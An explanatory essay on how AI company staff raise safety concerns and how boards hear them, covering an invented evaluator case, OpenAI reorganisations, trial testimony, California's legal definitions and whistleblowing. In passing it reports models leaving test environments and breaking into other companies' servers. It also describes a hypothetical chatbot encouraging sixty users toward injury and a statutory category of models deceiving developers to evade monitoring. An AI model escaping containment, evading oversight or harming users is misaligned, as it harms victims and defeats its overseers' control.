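# Safety concerns in AI companies: how staff frame them and how boards are expected to act

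## The people and bodies between an AI company's staff and its board

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some of their staff come to believe that a model, or the company's own conduct, could cause serious harm. Such a belief is a safety concern, although people disagree about which harms count. The board of directors is a small group that oversees the company and has authority over its largest decisions. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and owe the company legal duties. Management, which consists of the chief executive and the other executives, sits between staff and the board and runs the company from day to day. Directors learn most of what they know about a model through management, so an engineer's concern can change in meaning or be left out before any director considers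 it.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine this base model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and they alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other parts, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful content. Finally, the company deploys the system, either externally to customers or the public, or internally for its own use.

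These stages overlap in practice, so a company may release a slightly different version of a model from the one its staff tested, and it may already be using a model internally before any public launch. Companies are also under financial pressure to release models, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and a finished model earns little until customers can use it.

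Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A safety framework is the company's published set of rules for this testing and for the safeguards each level of ability requires. The results often leave room for competent people to disagree about whether the model is ready. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Testing is harder still for agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that pre-deployment tests alone are a poor guide to how agents will behave in use. New grounds for concern can also appear after release.

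Several kinds of staff work on safety. Researchers study how to make models behave as intended, evaluators test for dangerous abilities, and "red teams" attack the model to find its weaknesses. Engineers build filters and monitoring, and security staff guard the trained model against theft. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and makes recommendations about capability levels and safeguards. A product manager or contractor with no safety role can also raise a concern.

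### What a board does and does not do

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the *Directors and Officers* provisions of the Delaware Code, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, other people manage the business under the board's direction. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, add reviewing risk policies and monitoring executives' performance. Directors do not ordinarily run tests, supervise researchers or draw up the launch schedule.

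Most directors serve part-time. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025) found that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies, met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 a decade earlier. About a third met five times or fewer. About 86% of directors were independent, meaning roughly that they had no job at the company and no close ties to it. The average independent director sat on 2.1 public company boards. A frontier AI company's board may well meet more often, but its outside directors still see the company only at intervals, unlike the managers who work there every day.

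The board has a few large powers. It can dismiss the chief executive, and major transactions need its approval. In some companies, a body at board level can also stop a release. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has that power, according to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that has followed the company's restructuring closely. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees this work. Dismissing the chief executive is too blunt a response to a problem such as a test that should have been repeated, so directors are more likely to ask questions, call for an outside opinion or tell management to wait.

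Directors have a legal duty, called fiduciary duty, to use these powers with care and loyalty for the company or, in a charity, for its mission. To meet the duty of care, they must inform themselves before they decide. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's interests rather than their own, and to try to make sure the company obeys the law.

### Three legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, can usually remove them, and can sue them if they breach their duties. In explaining its own structure, Anthropic argued that all the key accountability mechanisms in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

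Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that a Delaware court held in July 2026 that it could not judge such directors by the price-focused standard that can apply when control of an ordinary corporation changes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it considered this form insufficient because the law lets directors weigh the public's interests without making them answerable to the public. It therefore gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the right to elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a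 majority.

A charity can also control a company by holding the legal right to choose its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the structure took effect in October 2025. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at that time, so they had to consider the charity's mission in one role and the company's balance of interests in the other.

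The choice of form affects what directors may weigh against profit. It does not tell them that a particular model has a problem.

### How directors depend on management

The OECD notes that outside directors do not typically have the same access to information as a company's key managers. They have few ways to find out for themselves what happens in the business. Managers write the papers for board meetings, choose which test results to include and decide which staff will present them. Much of this filtering is unavoidable, because a director who reads for a few days each quarter cannot work through raw test logs.

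Delaware's statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should review management's information critically. Cutter's *Bridging the Board–Management Gap with AI* (2025) gives the practical rule that a board may rely on what management provides if there are no red flags, but notes that the gap between what directors and management know can be severe.

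The difficulty with that rule is that often only staff and managers have seen a red flag about an unreleased model. If managers are the board's only source, directors may be legally entitled to rely on them and still be wrong about the model. Regulators, journalists and outside evaluators sometimes supply the missing information, but seldom before a release.

### The chain from a concern to a decision

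An invented case illustrates the route. Ines is an evaluator at a frontier AI company that plans to release a model in nine days. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and the test report places the new model just below that level. Ines sees that the report describes a version from three weeks earlier, and engineers have since done more post-training. She tries forty of the test questions on the current version and gets fuller answers than the report records.

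The chain starts when someone notices a problem. Ines noticed the mismatch because she could see the version number and had permission to query the current model. If the company had kept the test report within a small group, or given her a different task that week, it might have released the product with the mismatch.

Ines must then judge that it is a safety matter. It could equally look like outdated documentation, and a colleague might fairly object that forty questions are not a proper test. If she files it as a documentation error, it goes into a queue that nobody responsible for the release decision reads, and the concern is lost without anyone having suppressed it.

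Next she has to report it, either to her manager or through a reporting channel, a formal and sometimes anonymous route for concerns inside the company. She may hesitate because she doubts her result, fears for her job or does not know which route to take. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise possible violations through a "Raising Concerns Policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published rules, scored the framework at 25% for speak-up culture because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The score reflects what the document promises, so it is weak evidence of how managers at OpenAI treat people who use the policy.

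Ines's report might also count as whistleblowing, in which an insider tells someone who could act on it, inside or outside the company, about wrongdoing or danger. The law might not protect her, though. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that many existing protections focus on violations of the law, whereas releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not break any law. They also left open whether protections should cover contractors, since wider coverage brings more accountability but costs companies more.

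Ines's manager can now order new tests, propose extra safeguards for the launch, conclude that the difference is too small to matter, or escalate the concern to someone with more authority to act on it. A manager who is responsible for the launch date has a reason to prefer the mildest interpretation. The wording can also soften as people pass the concern along. After two or three retellings, "the model may be over the threshold" can become "some follow-up testing is under way", and each person may have thought the new phrase was accurate. Still, most concerns should go no further than managers. Ines may be wrong, and a manager who repeats the tests and finds nothing has handled the concern properly.

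If the disagreement remains, directors have to learn of it, and timing alone can prevent that. A board that meets 7.1 times a year averages a little over seven weeks between meetings, and Ines's model ships in nine days. Delaware law lets directors act without waiting for the next scheduled meeting, since they may confer by telephone, or act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing. But someone has to alert them, and a company with no rule about which concerns go to the board leaves that choice to the executives whose decision is in question. The matter may also reach directors as one line in a long set of papers.

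Then directors must act. They could ask to see both sets of answers, hear from Ines and her manager together, or tell the chief executive to postpone the launch. They may fail to act because no director understands the test well enough to press the point, or because the board trusts a chief executive who says the risk is small. Some directors may also think forty questions are too little evidence to justify the cost of a delay, which is a defensible view.

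Finally, Ines should hear back. OpenAI's framework partly provides for this by letting employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff may get no reply for ordinary reasons, such as confidentiality or because nobody is responsible for sending one. If Ines hears nothing, she can't tell whether her concern was carefully considered or her message was lost. She may then keep the next concern to herself, or take this one to a regulator or a newspaper.

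### Must the board hear staff directly?

The question that runs through all of this is whether a board must hear staff directly or whether a well-informed management is enough.

The OECD's principles recommend that workers be able to raise concerns about illegal or unethical practices freely with the board, and that boards give them confidential access to an independent director, often a member of the audit or ethics committee. They also suggest that outside directors have access to certain managers, such as the head of risk management, which would give the board a second source of information without a direct channel to every employee.

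Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), however, argue in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards* that outside directors are useful because they know less than managers, which leads them to question and challenge. In practice, directors who receive raw technical complaints may also be unable to tell the serious ones from the rest, and managers may lose the authority to settle disputes that they understand better than the board does.

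Kirwan and colleagues accept that governance sometimes fails because someone deliberately withholds information from the board, which matters a good deal in a case like Ines's. A director can challenge a test report without being an expert, but is unlikely to ask whether it describes the right version of the model unless someone has hinted that it may not. Ines's managers could be well informed and still say nothing to the board, so a well-informed management is enough only if it also passes on the facts that count against its own plans.

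The OECD's wording covers illegal or unethical practices, and Ines has not necessarily seen any. She and her manager may disagree, in good faith, about what forty answers show, and a channel for reporting misconduct is poorly suited to that dispute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more suitable scheme, though it is meant for outside evaluators working with a developer, not for employees. Significant concerns would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if particularly serious or unresolved, and in exceptional cases to government. If a company applied this scheme to staff, the result would depend heavily on who may declare a concern unresolved. If only the senior employee can, the board still hears what management chooses to send. Allowing Ines to do so would bring directors some concerns that turn out to be mistaken,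 and they would need time and technical help to identify them.

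## What safety means inside AI companies

Almost anyone at a frontier AI company would call Ines's worry about biological weapons a safety concern. People agree less on whether the term covers a teenager who grows dependent on a chatbot, or a handful of firms coming to control most of the world's AI. Staff, executives, legislators and the lawyers who draft a company's agreements use the word "safety" for all of these, but each may have only some of them in mind.

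### Five senses of the word

For much of the public, safety means protecting the people who use a product, especially children. A chatbot can give a sick person bad advice, reinforce someone's delusions or talk to a child about self-harm. Staff who work on this write rules for the model's answers, build age checks and study conversations that went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety* news page covers very different kinds of work, including new protections for teenagers, from October 2026, and Control Room, a way of tracking and stopping AI workloads that the company announced in November.

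Misuse is a different problem because the danger comes from the user. The model does what the user asks, but the user wants to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Companies respond by training models to refuse, filtering requests and closing accounts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's advertised head of preparedness job covered misuse and cybersecurity threats, among other severe risks.

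Other staff worry about the model itself. Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Control is the effort to limit the damage if it does not, by confining and monitoring the model and keeping the ability to shut it down. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cautions against assuming "alignment by default", because lessons from today's training methods may not hold for later systems.

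Security staff protect the company's computers and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, so most other safeguards depend on security. Companies don't always call this work safety; OpenAI's news pages, for example, have a separate heading for security.

The last sense of safety concerns who ends up with power. A model could be harmless to its users, hard to misuse, obedient and well guarded, and still give one company or government far too much influence. Obedience may even make this worse. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about this concern in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said her team had been particularly concerned that a few companies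 would control a disproportionate share of AI capability. The Musk and Altman camps raised a version of the same concern, each accusing the other man of seeking control, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

A concern about power is the hardest of the five to raise inside a company. No pre-release test measures it, and the managers who would receive the complaint run the business it concerns.

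### Safety as a name for censorship

Some critics think companies say "safety" when they mean that a chatbot will refuse a crude joke, lecture the user or avoid an unpopular political view. A milder complaint is that chatbots are too cautious. For example, a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal has a good reason to ask, and a refusal could do harm.

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. In sworn testimony, he presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, though people often attribute the censorship view to him. He argued that only developers with no profit motive could keep AI from "killing us all", but later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. When OpenAI's lawyer suggested that xAI had trained its chatbot, Grok, on racist and sexist material, Musk replied that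 reading such material does not make the reader racist or sexist.

In that testimony, Musk used "safety" to mean human survival and treated offensive content as a lesser matter, so he did not equate safety with censorship. A person can consistently fear extinction and dislike chatbots that refuse too much. But the position is harder to defend given the rest of Grok's record. Axios noted that the chatbot had created nonconsensual images of adults and explicit images of children, and a rule against such images protects real people.

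The trial produced little evidence of how xAI's staff use the word "safety". The judge allowed only limited questioning about the company's safety record, Lopatto and Robertson reported in live coverage for The Verge.

Two people can both appeal to safety and want opposite things, as an older dispute described at the same trial shows. Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in 2017, testified about the staff meeting at which Musk announced his departure. Musk was worried about what would happen if the rival laboratory DeepMind were first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Achiam was worried about speed. It sounded to him as if Musk wanted to race, which he thought "obviously unsafe and reckless", and he objected. Lopatto and Field, who also covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Achiam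 said Musk then called him a jackass, which Musk denied.

### How OpenAI divides the work

A company's organisation chart gives some idea of which kinds of safety it takes seriously. In December 2023 OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three groups, according to The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning future AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of the company's most general models.

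Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, gave a newer list of OpenAI's safety teams under oath in May 2026. According to Lopatto and Field, the safety systems team handles guardrails and evaluations, and the preparedness team applies the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework. An alignment team helps train models in line with human values. A model policy team develops the "model spec", a document on how models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. Kolter said about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety.

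That figure includes several kinds of work, so it can't be compared with narrower counts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Both men could be right, because a company can hire many people to build filters for its products while its group working on long-term dangers shrinks. A director who hears only the total would not notice that decline.

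Campbell testified to roughly this kind of change. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and was on its AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she recalled a research-focused company where people commonly talked about AGI and safety. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she told the court. OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams, hers and Superalignment. It offered the members other jobs, but about half of her team left instead, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026). Campbell said she saw no way to continue the work she wanted to do.

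Superalignment ended in May 2024, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported at the time, though Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony places both closures around the end of that year. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote as he left that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI says a team's work continues after the team closes. In 2024 the company said it was integrating Superalignment's work more deeply with its research teams. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of the research that both closed groups did. His claim is plausible for Superalignment, since his list includes an alignment team. For AGI readiness, the claim is harder to check, because nothing on the list obviously corresponds to Campbell's worry about concentrated power. OpenAI declined to comment when TechCrunch asked about its current approach to aligning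 AGI.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell, who had left OpenAI more than a year before she testified, so her testimony is better evidence about 2024 than about 2026. She also made concessions that did not help Musk's side, accepting that building AGI probably requires a lot of money and saying she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called that opinion speculative. The court did not decide whether her account was fair. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, and she dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

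OpenAI has kept reorganising, so Kolter's list may already be out of date:

- In February 2026 it disbanded a mission alignment team and moved the members to other roles, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026).
- In July it merged safety with research under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).
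- In August the Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded the preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both sides of the August dispute. Nobody contests that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. This puts the people who assess a danger next to the engineers who can fix it, whereas a central team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them. The drawback is that no single team may see all the risks together. An engineer with a purely biological concern knows where to take it, but if a concern crosses subjects or fits none of them, nobody below the head of safety is clearly responsible for it.

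David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 with a call for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He was criticising how the company works, and no test of a particular model would confirm or refute that criticism.

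OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage. The company contains models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them internally, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. This description covers two of the five senses of safety in some detail.

### What AI researchers worry about

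The largest relevant survey gives only indirect evidence of which senses of safety matter most to the people who build AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected authors' names from AI papers posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The team, based at University College London, emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

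About 77% of the survey's respondents worked in universities or research organisations and the other 23% in industry or the public sector, so the results do not reflect the views of company staff alone. The survey was available only in English, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. It also predates the AI agents of 2026, which could have changed some people's views about control.

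One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories by hand, giving some answers as many as three. No worry dominated. These are the categories closest to the senses of safety, with a few others for comparison:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
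| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Security | 1.2% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% put existential risk first, which they see as a corrective to the attention "AI safety" gives to long-term, speculative dangers. The figure depends a good deal on how they drew the categories. They counted existential risk separately from alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to about 10%, or somewhat less, since one answer could fall under several headings. But they combined four kinds of misuse and careless use to reach nearly 25%. The question also asked for a single worry, so someone who wrote "fake news" may still think that losing control of AI is a serious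 danger.

The survey supports the more modest conclusion that AI researchers as a group do not share one idea of what could go wrong. Respondents at firms were somewhat more likely than the rest to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. If that means publishing the weights, it would spread power more widely but make guarding the weights pointless, so two senses of safety can conflict.

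### A precise definition and an unpublished one

Legislators need a more precise term than "safety". California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses "catastrophic risk", which section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model.

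The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human did it.
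- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, and risk from the federal government's lawful activity. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

This definition is deliberately narrow. It covers the most extreme cases of misuse and loss of control, and it includes security only when a theft or break-in could lead to one of them. It mostly excludes ordinary harm to users. It also excludes concentrated power, however extreme, unless that power comes about through one of the listed acts.

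OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware use a broader term, "safety and security". On these matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets the phrase, so outsiders do not know which decisions the rule covers. The group has asked the company to publish the contract language.

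### Two harms under several definitions

Two hypothetical cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, a chatbot talks with isolated and distressed people for a year. It encourages the worst ideas of sixty of them, in separate conversations, and all sixty are seriously injured as a result. In the second, a model leaves its test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's servers, much as OpenAI's models did in the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The repairs cost $2 million and nobody is hurt.

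| Definition | Chatbot that harms sixty users | Model that leaves its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting users | Yes | No |
| Preventing misuse | No, since the users meant no harm | No, since nobody told it to attack |
| Alignment and control | Arguably | Yes |
| Security | No | Yes |
| Concentrated power | No | No |
| California's "catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly not | Only if much greater harm was foreseeable |
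| OpenAI's "safety and security" | Unclear | Very probably |

The chatbot injures more than 50 people but falls outside the California definition, because they were not hurt in a single incident. Section 1107 does not define the word "incident" alone, so a lawyer might argue that the faulty update behind all sixty conversations was the single incident. Even then, the model would have to do one of the things the definition lists, and giving bad encouragement is not clearly any of them.

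The escaped model comes closer to qualifying, although it injures nobody. Evading control is on the list, and the test is what could foreseeably have happened, so the small repair bill does not rule it out. The escape may be evidence of a catastrophic risk if the model could plausibly have gone on to shut down a hospital network, but probably not if it could do little more than copy files.

California also defines a "critical safety incident", and here the results are less tidy. The term covers four things:

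- access to the weights, changes to them or theft of them, without authorisation, that leads to injury or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

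The escaped model might meet the last of these if it deceived its developer, but it doesn't meet the one on loss of control because it hurt nobody. The chatbot did cause bodily injury, so someone could argue that a model that ignores its developer's rules is out of control. That stretches the phrase "loss of control", although the section doesn't define it.

These differences determine who must be told. The statute protects reports by "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines, who tests whether models will help with biological weapons, very likely qualifies. A colleague who studies how chatbots affect lonely users may not, even if she is the first to notice that a model has escaped, because the definition depends only on job responsibilities.

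Company rules sort concerns in a similar way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop further development if a model reaches a critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. The sixty conversations involve none of these abilities, so the rule gives no one a reason to report them to the people who apply it. The conversations would more likely go to the product and policy staff who handle complaints about the chatbot's answers. Those staff may be good at fixing the answers but may never have referred a matter to a director.

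The unpublished definition of "safety and security" matters most at board level. If the term includes harm to distressed users, OpenAI's directors could not consider lost revenue when deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot. If it doesn't, they could balance that harm against stockholders' returns, as directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily do. The company's news page supports the broader reading because it lists protections for teenagers under "Safety". The agreements support the narrower reading because they cover risks to teenagers in a separate clause, though the drafters may have done this only for emphasis.

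A broad definition also has a drawback, because a board that must hear about every harmful conversation will soon stop reading about them. If a company added up similar injuries over a year and told directors when the total passed a threshold, the board would learn about the sixty users without receiving each complaint. California's test cannot do this because it considers only single incidents. Until a company adopts such a threshold, an employee who wants directors to hear about the chatbot has a reason to call the problem an alignment failure. That label may be accurate if the model had learned to please its users at the expense of their interests, but it could also lead the board to picture a model escaping human control when the urgent problem is sixty injured people.

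## Why staff speak up, stay silent or go outside

Suppose Ines's manager reads her forty answers and decides to release the model anyway. She can keep raising her concern inside the company, drop it, resign, sign an open letter, write to a regulator or talk to a journalist. Dropping it is easiest for her, but then the board learns nothing. Continuing to raise it internally may annoy the people who decide her pay and her next project, but it gives directors their best chance of seeing the details before the nine days are up. With the other options, the concern tends to reach the board indirectly, through headlines, lawyers or politicians, and often after the decision.

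### Staying quiet

Some people with serious worries keep quiet because they want to keep their influence. In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. The company spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes one employee who worried that their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down, and another who thought that theirs could not contain an AGI. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke out publicly.

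That calculation is reasonable for any one person, but if everyone makes it, directors hear from none of the people who know most. But the report can't show how common such worries were, because it omits the names of the employees and their companies, and its excerpts were chosen to support a case for government action.

Other staff stay quiet because they don't know about their company's internal reporting system or don't trust it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies and reported in 2025 that many did not know, understand or trust these systems. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. Another expected subtle penalties rather than dismissal for using it, so a rule against firing people who report would not reassure that person. AIWI campaigns for companies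 to publish their whistleblowing policies, and people who agree to talk to such a group may be warier than their colleagues. However, AIWI did form a fairly good impression of at least one company's system.

A survey could show how widespread this distrust is. AIWI designed one with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate what they report. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, which protects respondents but will make the answers harder to interpret. AIWI also promises on its recruitment page to collect no metadata, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. It may mean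 two different things by the word, but the apparent contradiction could well deter nervous employees from taking part.

Engineers elsewhere describe something closer to resignation than fear. Alessia Vlasceanu, a doctoral researcher, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), they could readily name problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many wanted safeguards they felt unable to put in place. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers blamed deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed over rigour.

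The study relies on the engineers' own accounts, and engineers who never built a safeguard have some reason to blame the organisation. It also covers a much wider group than frontier AI companies, some of which employ whole teams to look for dangers. But deadlines and promotion criteria affect those teams too. If the Manchester findings apply to them, changing what managers reward would help more than a new hotline.

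### What leaving OpenAI could cost in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign extremely broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which could be worth a very large sum. The non-disparagement terms barred them from criticising the company, even if the criticism was based entirely on public facts, and had no end date.

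Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of case studies from AIWI. He described his decision on the online forum LessWrong, and the agreement's terms became a national controversy. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them. AIWI cites a LessWrong post for the claim that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The figure of five would miss anyone who was released but didn't say so publicly.

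OpenAI's terms for departing staff affected oversight as well as the people who signed them. Somebody who has just left knows the company's recent problems and no longer needs a good reference from the manager responsible. Outside directors and regulators would find such a person unusually useful, but the terms gave that person a strong financial reason not to criticize the company to anyone.

A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Because whistleblower laws left out many of the risks that worried them, they asked AI companies to commit to four things:

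- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets.
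- They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Only the second request would connect staff to directors. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

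OpenAI has since removed its equity policy, The Information reported, and AIWI notes that the company published its whistleblowing policy after public pressure over the terms. The first request has therefore largely succeeded at OpenAI, but progress on the second is less clear. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law now protect some AI whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

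AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing California's law and a proposed federal one, but concedes elsewhere in the same collection that the direct link is unknown. The more cautious account is better supported. His refusal exposed a problem that legislators later addressed, but they may have had other reasons to act.

### Resigning in public

An employee who resigns can speak more freely but loses a salary, any unvested shares and, usually, access to the models. In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within days of each other, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*.

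The most widely read resignation was Jacob Coxon's, in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he criticised the two for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risk well but were racing anyway because they believed any rival would be less responsible.

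Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more worried. Both men stayed in their jobs, so people who share a grave view of the risk can still disagree about whether leaving helps.

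Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention, which grew when chief executives of frontier AI companies also called for a slowdown. It's hard to say how much of that was due to Coxon, because those executives were already under pressure over models that had broken into other companies' computers that summer.

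His complaint was also awkward for a board. Directors can order another test or delay a release, but neither addresses the charge that the whole race is reckless. A board could pull its company out of the race, but it would then have to decide whether Anthropic's theory about its rivals is right.

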